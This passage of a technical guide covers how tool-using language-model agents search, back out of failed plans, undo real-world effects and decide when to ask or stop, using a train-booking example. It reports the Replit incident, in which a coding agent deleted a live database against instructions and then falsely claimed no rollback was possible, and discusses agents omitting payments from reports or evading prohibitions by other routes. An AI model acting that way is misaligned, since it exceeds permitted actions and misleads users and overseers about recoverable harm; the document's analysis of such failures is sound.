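| ToolChain | 68.5% | 74.7% | 90.8% |

Depth-first search barely improved on ReAct here, and did worse than ReAct at booking trips. This version was simpler than DFSDT, but Zhuang and colleagues suggest that search also helped less with booking because the tools returned precise error messages, which let an agent on a single path correct its plan. Search methods generally did better with the spreadsheet and household tasks, which had more functions and less helpful feedback. Improving a tool's error messages may therefore reduce the need for search.

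### The cost of searching

If a task takes five steps and each step has three plausible calls, the full tree has 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 calls. Depth-first search makes only five calls if the model's first choice is always right, but it may make nearly all 363 if an early choice is wrong and the model is slow to abandon it.

The model also rereads the path before each new call, so token use grows faster than the number of calls. LATS used an average of 173,290 tokens for each HotPotQA question that it answered correctly, and most of those questions take no more than four steps. Zhou and colleagues recommend LATS for difficult tasks such as programming, or when performance matters more than efficiency. Two other search methods in their comparison used slightly more tokens and answered fewer questions.

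ToolChain saves time because it extends a plan by one step before comparing it with the others, whereas Monte Carlo tree search follows each plan to the end. Zhuang and colleagues report that it ran 416% faster as a result. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) still describes near-exhaustive search as a critical bottleneck in long tasks, and proposes a search that adapts to the model's uncertainty. This seems sensible for the train task, where the model hardly needs alternatives to its first search but has to guess which station to change trains at.

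### Judging when a branch is dead

A search helps only if its ratings separate good branches from bad ones. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's ratings from LATS, its HotPotQA score fell from 63% to 37%, below the score from taking the best of 50 ReAct attempts. Removing the written notes on failures lowered the score by only five points. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) warns that unreliable ratings can also lead a search to systematically use its budget on poor parts of the tree.

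*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) examined tree search separately from the judge that evaluates its candidates. Tree search worked well with a perfect judge, which had access to the right answer. GPT-4 was the best of the real models tested as judges, and most open models of the time were mediocre. The results of a search therefore depend on the model's ability to judge candidates, which it may lack on the tasks where it needs help.

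A model wastes calls and builds on a mistake if it continues a branch that can't succeed, and it may never return to a good branch it abandons. The risk of losing the right branch also grows with each step. If a judge has a 10% chance of rejecting the right branch at each step, it will keep that branch through five steps only 59% of the time.

When a failure is temporary, DFSDT makes giving up early more harmful. If the search from Lyon to Chambéry times out and the model gives up, the software lists that search as tried and instructs the model to propose something else, even though the right response was to repeat the call. The model has to diagnose the error correctly before deciding whether to retry or backtrack.

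In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a separate reviewer, also a language model, checks the agent's trajectory for dead ends at intervals, and the agent can request a review as well. The reviewer receives warning signs such as repeated actions, steps with no effect, and returns to the same state. It rates urgency, u, from 0 to 1, and the next review comes after `L_min + (1 − u) × (L_max − L_min)` steps. With limits of 4 and 20 steps, for example, a rating of 0.75 would bring the next review after 8 steps. A request from the agent only starts a review, so the agent's doubt alone doesn't end a promising branch.

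### Whether newer models still need outside search

A reasoning model can propose a route, find a problem with it and choose another, all within one trajectory. The results from 2023 already suggested that stronger models gain less from an outside search program:

| Comparison | Gain with GPT-3.5 | Gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DFSDT over ReAct, web APIs | 24.6 points | 13.9 points |
| ToolChain over ReAct, four sets of tool tasks | 9.2 points | 5.1 points |
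| LATS over *Reflexion*, short programs | 15.7 points | 1.7 points |

Part of this is a ceiling effect. With *Reflexion*, GPT-4 already solved 91% of the programming problems, which left little room for improvement.

The single path remains common in practice. *TreeSeeker* (2026) describes the ReAct loop as a dominant design for agents that research a question over many searches, and says that later systems have mostly strengthened it with better training and context management. It also argues that these agents may keep building on weak evidence when they should redirect their effort. The single path may therefore be popular as much for its simplicity and low running cost as for its results.

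The most direct recent test is *TreeFlex*, from Meta (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the tree but lets the model decide how to search it, with no formula to rank the branches. The model works in two roles. In the first, it sees a short summary of every saved node, chooses a node to continue from, and writes an instruction. In the second, it sees only the path to that node and carries out the instruction with the usual tools. It then saves a new node or proposes a solution, which the model in its first role can accept or reject.

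They trained a model with four billion parameters to work this way and tested it on 150 difficult research questions. All the methods could hold the same 32,768 tokens in the active context:

| Method | Correct answers | At least one correct answer in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| FoldAgent, which condenses finished side tasks | 42.8% | 55.3% |
| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 66.0% |

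On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, a nine-billion-parameter model solved 54.9% of tasks with TreeFlex and 43.3% with FoldAgent. Li and colleagues didn't report a ReAct result for that test, and the two systems were trained on slightly different sets of tasks.

The tree still helped small models in 2026, but this doesn't show that it would help the strongest ones. A tight context limit favours a method that leaves out failed branches, but large models can hold far more text. Earlier errors also didn't affect the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test. If that holds for tool use, a frontier model would gain less from leaving out failed branches.

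Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for a middle course. Their agent follows one path and goes back only when the reviewer decides it should. Across three benchmarks of long tasks, this raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. The search program's role seems to be shrinking, from choosing every branch to saving earlier states and helping the model return to them.

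### The assumption that exploring is harmless

All these methods need earlier choices to remain available after the agent has tried something else. Zhou and colleagues state that LATS requires an environment that can return to earlier states, which they consider feasible in many applications, including ToolBench. For many language tasks, they write, a program can return to any step by "simply copy-pasting historical text input".

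Copying the text restores only the context. In the search for a route to Turin, this was enough, because every call only looked something up. Now suppose that the user has asked the agent to buy the tickets, and the model books each train as soon as it finds it. This is the situation when DFSDT abandons Geneva and returns to the end of step 1:

| What the branch did | What the model now sees of it | What remains in the world |
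|---|---|---|
| Searched for trains to Geneva | The search, listed as tried | Nothing |
| Held a seat to Geneva | Nothing | A seat off sale for up to 15 minutes |
| Paid for the seat | Nothing | A €25 charge and a useless ticket |

The list of earlier attempts covers only the calls made directly from that point, so it leaves out the hold and the payment further down the branch. The model then books the route through Chambéry and reports a price of €43, but the user has paid €68.

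The DFSDT prompt includes the sentence "The state changes are irreversible, and you cannot return to a previous state," but the software then returns the model to an earlier node as if the later calls had never happened. This probably did little harm with tools that report the weather or sports results. The problem did not show up in WebShop either, because purchases in a simulated shop cost nothing. In a real shop, an agent that made 30 attempts could buy 29 unwanted products before the right one.

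*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) backtracks on websites by resetting the environment and repeating the calls that lead to the chosen node. This restores the earlier state in a test environment but requires extra calls. A live train service can't be reset, and if the repeated calls included `pay`, the customer would be charged again. The paper acknowledges that a real deployment would have to exclude actions with irreversible effects.

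*WebOperator* (2025) allows such actions but changes the tree after them. It checks for signs that a click has changed something, such as a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request, which usually changes data on a server. If it confirms the change, it discards all earlier states and makes the current one the new root. After paying for the ticket to Geneva, the agent could still choose the route through Chambéry, but it would already own the Geneva ticket and have to treat the €25 as spent.

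ToolChain avoids the problem by searching over plans and running only the one it chooses. But a plan can't include a result that no tool has returned yet, so the model would plan without the information that the train from Geneva arrives too late. A better approach for the train service is to let the search program call `search_trains` freely, but call `hold_seat` and `pay` only after it has found a complete route. A client could enforce this with MCP's `readOnlyHint` if it trusts the server.

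This separation works only if look-up tools can provide everything the agent needs to choose. A timetable may list a seat that another customer has just taken, and the agent may find out only when it tries to hold that seat. It also can't be sure that the customer's card will work until it calls `pay`. The agent should hold both seats before it pays for either, so that the customer isn't left with a ticket for only the first train if the second hold fails.

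## Undoing what a call has done in the world

An agent can delay commitment by holding both seats before paying for either, so that abandoning the plan leaves little to undo. It can also make a compensating call, which offsets an earlier call, as `cancel_hold` does for `hold_seat`. Or software can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of all or part of the world state.

| Means | What it does | What it needs | In the train service |
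|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Puts back an earlier state | A saved copy and permission to write it back | Not available, because a customer's agent can't reset the company's bookings |
| Compensating call | Adds a new effect that offsets the old one | A suitable tool and usually an identifier | `cancel_hold` releases a seat, but no tool returns a payment |
| Delaying the commitment | Puts off lasting effects until the plan is settled | A provisional step, such as a hold or a draft | Hold every seat first, then pay |

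In planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (2026) applies this definition to language models. By this definition, `hold_seat` is reversible while the hold lasts, but `pay` isn't, because no sequence of the four train tools returns the money. A clerk with a refund tool might be able to reverse the same payment, so reversibility depends on the agent's tools and permissions as well as on the call.

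### Compensating calls

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. A long transaction can keep others waiting for the data it uses, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Other users' transactions can run between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the partial result. If the third step fails, for example, the system compensates for the second step and then for the first.

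Other people can see and act on a step before the system compensates for it. If an agent holds the last seat on a train and releases it ten minutes later, another customer may already have bought a more expensive ticket.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, apply sagas to agents. Their example is a trip for which the agent has booked a flight and a hotel when the car booking fails. Their software, RAC, sits between the agent and its tools:

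1. It records every call in a log, with the arguments and the result.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC repeats the call after a pause.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model to find an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log and makes the compensating call for each completed one. It takes the inputs from the log, such as the confirmation number that it needs to cancel the flight.
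5. It adds a report of what it has undone to the agent's context.

RAC has to identify which tool reverses which. It first checks the MCP tool definitions, where a developer can declare such pairs, then the settings of the agent's software. If neither lists a reversing tool, it queries a language model.

An earlier system, SagaLLM, has a language model write the whole plan, including the compensating calls and their inputs. Perera and colleagues argue that this gives the model more chances to hallucinate and can lead to resource-intensive rounds of replanning. They report that on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and token use than recovery methods that rely on a language model.

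RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating call for it, which would be dangerous in the train service. Suppose the agent has paid €19 for the train to Chambéry and then can't get a seat to Turin. RAC would find no compensating call for `pay` and skip it, then call `cancel_hold` for the seat that the customer has already paid for. The service would presumably reject that call, and RAC would report the failed cancellation but not the €19 payment.

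Perera and colleagues call the assumption a simplification that may need more work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) make the opposite choice. Their software puts an unknown tool in the most cautious class unless a trusted server's hints justify a lower one. That seems the better default, because a missing entry more likely means that nobody wrote one than that the tool is harmless.

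A compensating call can also fail like any other, and a refund that times out needs the same care as a payment that does.

### Delaying the commitment

Holding both seats first reduces the risk on the route through Chambéry but doesn't remove it, because the agent still has to make two payments and the card may be declined for the second. The developer could remove the remaining risk by letting `pay` accept several holds and charge for all of them or none, which an agent can't guarantee by ordering its calls carefully.

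Delaying the decision also keeps seats from other customers, which is the problem sagas were meant to avoid. The 15-minute limit on a hold protects the train company from slow agents.

Software can enforce the delay. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a system called Atomix, which lets reversible effects go ahead and holds back irreversible ones. The same approach works for email if the agent saves drafts and sends them at the end. Delaying doesn't work when the agent's next decision depends on the effect, for example on a reply to the email. The agent can then only make the hardest-to-undo calls as late as possible.

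### Restoring a checkpoint

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can restore the world state only in part. Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring it exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or the person it acts for, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
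- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Files in a private workspace often meet all three conditions, so programming tasks suit this method well. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built such a system (they are a different team from the one behind ToolChain). It works like this:

1. Before each decision by the model, the software saves the context and records any changes to the files in the workspace.
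2. If the model judges that it is stuck, it calls a tool that lists earlier points it could return to, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. It calls a second tool with the point it has chosen and a note on what it has learned.
4. The software restores the context and the files to that point. It copies the earlier results from its log and doesn't run the calls again.
5. It adds the notes from all abandoned attempts to the restored context.

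The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. When the agent submitted its work, it learned only which requirement had failed first. A run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
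|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where AgentRewind's advantage comes from. The agent had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and then list a set of files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. When the agent could only continue, it repaired the program but ran the listing tool in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. In the run with restarts, each restart recovered the original files but erased the repairs, and the agent failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to the point just before it, and finished the task with both the repairs and the original files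 intact.

These tasks probably favour rollback, because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as rewriting a code repository's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test of command-line work, the gain over continuing was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The feedback after each submission also helped the agent detect that it was stuck. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks, which an agent working for an ordinary user may not have.

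### What should survive a rollback

To see which parts of AgentRewind mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on the same tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, but no notes | 51.2% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |

The last two versions did worse than simply continuing, which completed 62.2%. Restoring only the context did the most harm, probably because the model's record no longer matched the files, as in the search that left an unrecorded ticket to Geneva. Without notes, the model returned to its earlier position with no record of why it had left, so it could make the same choice again.

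A rollback can also make the agent's notes false. Suppose the agent is working with a resettable test copy of the train service and pays for a seat to Geneva before finding that the onward train arrives too late. After a rollback, the timetable from Geneva is still correct, but the customer no longer has a ticket, so any note saying that the customer has one is now false.

Yu and colleagues designed Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR) to keep these two kinds of information apart. Once its reviewer has decided that a branch is dead, RIR takes these steps:

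1. A language model finds the stretch of the trajectory that probably caused the failure.
2. Within that stretch, it looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is absent, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.
3. It extracts lessons from the part that the agent is about to abandon.
4. The software restores the world state and the context, and puts the updated lessons in the system prompt.

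The memory that survives has four parts, none of which describes the current state:

| Part | Example after the failed route through Geneva |
|---|---|
| Objective | Reach Turin before noon |
| Knowledge of the environment | The earliest arrival from Geneva is at 14:10 |
| History of attempts | An earlier attempt got as far as paying for a seat to Geneva |
| Latest failure | The connection in Geneva was too late |

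The third row records that the payment happened in an earlier attempt, which stays true after the rollback. The agent should recheck any observation that depended on an action the rollback undid before relying on it.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. GA-Rollback is an earlier method that restores previous states. All methods had the same limits on the number of steps, and the table gives average success over the three benchmarks:

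| Model | ReAct | *Reflexion* | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

With two of the three models, GA-Rollback did worse than an agent that never rolled back. It rolled back about three times per science task, while RIR did so about once. Rolling back uses steps, so it is worthwhile only if it removes a real obstacle. The step limit may also explain the only result in which RIR didn't come first. On GAIA, with 24 steps per question, Qwen3.8-27B scored 50.7% with RIR and 52.6% with *Reflexion*, which keeps lessons but restores nothing.

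On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.8% of the time with full RIR, 70.5% with the lessons alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 67.9% with ReAct. The lessons and rollback each helped only a little on their own. The evidence on when to review is less consistent. Replacing RIR's adaptive schedule with a fixed one lowered success to 69.0%, but the fixed schedule did slightly better than the adaptive one when scheduled reviews were the only trigger.

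### Whether going back is worth the energy

After a temporary failure, an agent can restart the task, roll back part of it, or resume from where it stopped. Resuming repeats the least work but leaves the failed call in the context. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) compares the three on 30 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard that Qwen3 30B normally completed. The researchers made one call fail in each run, either near the start or about 70% of the way through. Rollback restored the conversation and the tools to their state at the user's latest message, so the agent repeated only the work since then.

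Their measure is energy per successful goal, `(S + R) / p`, where S is the energy used before the failure, R is the average energy used after it, and p is the share of runs that end correctly. A method that saves energy in each run can still lose on this measure if it fails more often. These are the results for a late tool error:

| Method | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per successful goal |
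|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |
| Rollback | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |

The researchers then combined tool errors with timeouts. After late failures, rollback used 20.2% less energy per successful goal than restarting (95% confidence interval, 6.8% to 31.2% less). It used 3.6% less than resuming, but that interval ran from 21.0% more to 24.5% less, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

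After early failures, the pattern reversed. Rollback used 22.5% less energy than resuming (1.1% to 42.6%), and its 2.9% advantage over restarting could have been due to chance. So rollback was never clearly worse than either alternative after a tool failure, which makes it a reasonable default for this model. It isn't a reasonable default for every model, because for Mistral Small and gpt-oss, resuming used the least energy of the methods tested after late tool failures.

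Most of these failures produced an error. In a smaller experiment, the tools accepted a wrong action early in the task without returning an error. Excluding runs in which the agent corrected itself, 3 of 13 runs succeeded after resuming and 12 of 13 after restarting. The two groups contained different runs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

Panigrahy and colleagues didn't measure the energy needed to restore the tools, and they ran one task at a time on one machine. Their tools were simulations that software could reset, so the results don't apply to a live payment, which an agent can't roll back.

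### Effects that outlast a rollback

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems for reliable execution and finds similar limits. These systems' guarantees about outside effects all either depend on specific mechanisms, such as compensation, or exclude outside calls altogether.

Sending information is the clearest case of an action that can't be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email. Deleting the stored copy doesn't change what the recipient has read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the message.

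Money is easier to return, but a refund rarely restores the earlier state. If the train company kept €5 from each refund, cancelling a €35 ticket would leave the customer €5 poorer, and the €30 might take days to arrive. The customer may be content with that, but the user has to decide.

A checkpoint can also destroy other people's work. Restoring the train company's database to its condition before a payment at 14:05 would delete every booking that other customers had made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on a small scale with text files that the agent had edited. They compared three ways of undoing the edit:

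- Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased any changes that a colleague had made in the meantime.
- Restoring it only if nobody had touched the file avoided that loss, but left the agent's edit in place whenever someone had.
- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, as long as they had changed different paragraphs. If the changes overlapped, the program left the decision to a person.

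Compensating calls have the same weakness. If an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table returns the database to its starting state but also deletes the colleague's row. Comparing the state before and after would count this as a perfect recovery.

Few researchers have worked on these problems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 covered retrieving stored information, 127 updating it, 66 deleting it and only 27 rollback, the fewest for any operation recorded. Those 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory or reverse an unfinished workflow, so even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world. The survey covers research on persistent agents and isn't a full census, so commercial products may do better.

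### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without approval.

Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. The agent falsely replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he recovered the data.

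Replit's documentation already explained that a rollback reverses database changes as well as code edits, in a passage quoted by The Stack. The agent apparently couldn't read this. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

This account is plausible. If it is right, the false answer was partly a failure of specification, because the system had a way to recover but the model never received the text describing it. The account doesn't explain why the model answered confidently instead of saying that it didn't know. It also comes from the company responsible, and most of the other evidence comes from Lemkin's posts. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked" at empty query results, is weaker still, because the model wrote it afterwards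 in reply to questions.

The false answer could have done as much harm as the deletion. A user who believes the data is gone may not try to restore it, or may enter new data that a later rollback would erase. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

According to SaaStr, Replit responded by giving the agent access to the documentation and improving the rollback system. It also separated the development database, which the agent uses, from the production database, which holds live data. Replit now states in its documentation that changes during development don't directly modify a published app's live data. This separation is a form of delayed commitment, and it's more dependable than the other measures because it limits the damage even if the model misreads its instructions. Restoring a Replit checkpoint rolls back the database and the agent's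 memory together. This keeps them consistent, but the user may have to tell the agent again what went wrong.

### What a specification should say about reversibility

None of MCP's four behaviour hints indicates whether a call can be undone, so Waghmare and Sufi propose a scale from R0 to R4. R0 is for calls that only read, R1 for effects that the agent can reverse exactly, and R2 for those that it can offset at a limited cost. R4 covers disclosure to outsiders, among other things. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that did more than read, they put 115 in R4. When they derived ratings from the servers' hints, 118 of the 481 derived ratings differed from the ones they had assigned, partly because no combination of hints corresponds to R2.

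A single rating would be convenient for clients, but two careful developers could rate the same tool differently and both have good reasons. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the study's ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model, the results matched the originals in only 75 cases. Some of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

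It would be better for a specification to state the facts behind the rating. For the train service, supposing that the station office gives refunds minus a €5 fee, they could be:

| Fact | `hold_seat` | `pay` |
|---|---|---|
| Which call offsets the effect | `cancel_hold`, with the `hold_id` from the result | None; the customer has to ask the station office |
| Until when | Until payment, or for 15 minutes | Until departure |
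| What remains afterwards | Nothing | A €5 fee |
| Who receives information | Nobody outside the train company | The customer's bank |

The first row matters most because it would give RAC the pair it needs and stop a model from promising a refund that it can't make. If a tool has no compensating call, the developer should write "none", because a blank could also mean that the developer forgot to fill it in. The pair belongs in a machine-readable field for the client, and the description should repeat it for the model. For `pay`, one sentence would be enough: "No tool in this service can refund a payment."

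A tool's developer can't supply some of these facts. For example, the developer of a file-editing tool doesn't know whether the client saves a copy before each edit, or whether other people use the same folder. The agent's developer should add that information to the system prompt, along with instructions for restoring a backup, which Replit's agent seems to have lacked.

The main objections are that these statements make specifications longer and that servers may provide false ones, by mistake or on purpose. The added length is easy to limit because most tools only read data and need no such statement. Of the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated, 333 were in R0. A false claim that a call is reversible is worse than no claim because it encourages the agent to be careless, so a client should believe the claim only if it trusts the server or has tested the pair on data that doesn't matter.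 It also remains to be shown that models act more carefully after reading such statements. Waghmare and Sufi applied their scale to recorded runs, so no agent could change its behaviour in response.

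## When the model should stop, ask or admit failure

A warning such as "No tool in this service can refund a payment" helps only if the model acts on it, for example by checking the user's wishes before it pays. When a step has failed or can't succeed, an agent has four options:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Another permitted path remains | The direct trains are full, so the agent looks for a connection |
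| Ask | The user can supply a fact or a permission that the agent lacks | The user hasn't named a departure station |
| Decline | No available tool can do the job, or a rule forbids it | The user wants a refund, and the service has no refund tool |
| Report partial success | The agent has done some of the work and can't do the rest | The agent has paid for the first train, but the second is full |

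If a plan fails partway, the model's report has to cover the effects of the steps it already took. The user knows what to do next if the model says, "I have paid €19 for a seat to Chambéry, there is no seat from there to Turin, and only the station office can refund the ticket." "I couldn't find a seat to Turin" is also true, but it omits the €19 payment.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

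Suppose a user wants a morning train to Turin but doesn't say where from. Most of the user's earlier trips began in Lyon, so the model estimates a 90% chance that this one does too. Asking would take a moment of the user's attention, worth perhaps €1.

If the guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs C and a question costs c, then guessing costs `(1 − p) × C` on average. Asking is cheaper when this is more than c, or in other words when `p < 1 − c / C`. With invented costs for the train service, the answer changes from call to call:

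| What the agent does with its guess | Cost if wrong | Average cost of guessing | Cheaper choice | Certainty needed to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for trains | €0.05 | €0.005 | Guess | None |
| Holds a seat | €0.50 | €0.05 | Guess | None |
| Pays, with a refund available for a €5 fee | €5 | €0.50 | Guess | 80% |
| Pays, with no refund | €35 | €3.50 | Ask | 97% |

The third row assumes that the user notices the mistake in time to get the refund. If the user notices only half the time, a wrong guess costs €20 on average (half of €5 plus half of €35). Guessing then has an expected cost of €2, so the agent should ask. At these prices, the refund justifies a guess only if the user would catch the error at least 83% of the time.

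The agent can guess at one step and check with the user at a later one. It can search from Lyon straight away, then include the station when it asks the user to approve the price. This lets the user check the guess before the agent calls `pay`, without the agent having to ask an extra question.

Both p and c are hard to estimate. A model that estimates a 98% chance of being right but is right only 80% of the time will pay without asking and lose €7 on average. The cost of a question also rises with the number of questions, because a user who has to confirm twenty harmless searches may approve the payment without reading it. If the agent is working overnight, a question may hold up the task for hours. In that case, the agent can do everything that is easy to undo and leave the payment for the morning.

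### How a tool can ask the user

The model can simply write a question instead of a call. The client and the server can ask too, and each has different information:

| Who asks | When | Available information |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Before it writes a call | The user's request and the conversation |
| Client | Before it runs a call | The exact arguments and any behaviour hints |
| Server | During the call | Current records, such as the price and the state of the hold |

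The Model Context Protocol standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. It also recommends that clients request confirmation for sensitive operations and show the user the arguments before sending them. A client can ignore these recommendations and still conform to the standard.

For the server, the July 2026 revision of MCP provides an "input required" result. The purpose, as Model Context Protocol explains, is to let a tool obtain a confirmation or a missing value in the middle of a call. In the train service, `pay` could work like this:

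1. The model calls `pay` with H7302.
2. The server doesn't charge the card yet. It returns a result with the type `input_required` and a question for the user.
3. The client shows the question and collects the answer.
4. The client sends the original call again with the answer attached, under a new request number.
5. The server charges the card and returns an ordinary result.

The result in step 2 could be:

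```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_payment": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Pay €35 for the 07:50 from Lyon to Turin on 12 March 2027?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"confirm": {"type": "boolean"}},
          "required": ["confirm"]
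        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "aG9sZF9pZDpINzMwMg=="
}
```

The last field is optional data that the server writes for its own later use, and the client sends it back unchanged. Here it encodes `hold_id:H7302`. Because the data travels with the call, any copy of the server can finish the job without having stored anything. Under the old design, the server had to keep a connection open while the user decided. Supabase, a database company, runs its MCP server without stored sessions and couldn't easily ask users questions before the change. It now plans to ask them to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data.

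The server also writes the question from its own records. If the model had confused two holds, it might ask the user about the right train and then pay for the wrong one. The server's question would describe the train that H7302 actually reserves, so the user could spot the mistake.

The developer still has to handle two details. The user may take twenty minutes to answer, so the server has to check the hold again in step 5. If the user refuses, the server should return an error stating that the user refused, because "payment failed" could lead the model to try again or look for another way to pay.

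An input schema can also discourage asking. `search_trains` requires a departure station, so a model that starts writing the call has to put something in `from`. Constrained decoding doesn't help because, as *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) points out, it can't identify the right value among the legal ones. The developer could make `from` optional and have the server ask for it when it's missing. Or the description could include "If the user hasn't named a departure station, ask." That instruction works with any client, but only if the model follows it.

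### Testing whether models ask

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that checks whether an agent invented any of the arguments in a tool call. The grader traces each argument back through the conversation. An argument passes if the user provided it or an earlier API result contained it, and fails if the agent made it up. The grader must ignore whether the agent chose the right tool and whether the call will succeed.

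By this definition, "Lyon" is an invention if the model assumed it, but not if the model first looked up the user's earlier trips. A call to `hold_seat` with T533 also passes because the identifier comes from the search results, even though the train arrives four hours too late. The definition covers only invented values, so a good score doesn't mean that the calls were right.

*UniACE* (2026) uses a similar grader for tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard in which a required value is missing. It recognises five kinds of behaviour:

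| Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing value | Acceptable |
| Infers it correctly from the context | Acceptable |
| Explains what is missing and why it can't go on | Acceptable |
| Invents a value | Fail |
| Makes the call without the value | Fail |

The agent scores zero if it invents even one argument or makes a call when it should have asked. For every argument, the grader must check, "Did the user explicitly state this value?" A grader that applies this question literally would reject correct inferences, which the same instructions allow, and even an ordinary `hold_id`, which users never state. It could therefore report far more invented arguments for the same calls than a grader that accepts values from earlier results.

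*When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to produce many incomplete requests. Its benchmark, AskBench, starts with questions that have known answers. In half of the benchmark, the researchers remove or blur details that the answer depends on, such as a time period or a range of doses, and list every missing point. A language model plays the user and checks whether the model under test has asked about every point on the list. In medicine and mathematics, a single missed point can change the correct answer, so a model that asks about only one of two missing points may still get it wrong.

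The other half contains false claims instead of missing information. A comparable request to the train agent would be "Tickets are refundable, so buy all three and I'll choose later." The request includes every value the agent needs, so a model trained only to look for missing arguments would pay. The agent has to correct the user before it makes any call.

Tests of this kind also need to include complete requests. Otherwise a model could get full marks by asking about everything, even a search, where asking isn't worthwhile according to the cost comparison.

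How often agents stop seems to depend a good deal on how openly the system refuses. Kaynar and colleagues' agents gave false answers much less often when a tool denied permission than when it returned incomplete data without warning. In most runs where the tool denied permission, the agents admitted failure or gave no result, though only an admission helps the user.

Some measures of recovery count it as a failure when an agent honestly reports that it can't finish a task. Kraishan's measure, for example, compared the final state with that of a run without faults. If a missing tool was the only way to reach that state, an agent that rightly stopped and explained why still counted as a failure.

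### Obstacles and prohibitions

When an obstacle such as a full train or a broken server blocks one path, the right response is often to try another, as in the search for a route to Turin. A prohibition is different because it is a decision by someone entitled to make it, so reaching the same result by another path usually still breaks the rule.

An ordinary failure and a deliberate restriction can produce the same error message. Suppose `pay` returns `Error 403: payment refused`. If the customer's card has expired, paying with their second card is sensible. But if their employer has capped fares at €30, using a different card would evade the cap. A better message would include the rule and who can lift it: `Fare exceeds the €30 limit set by the account owner. Only the owner can approve it.`

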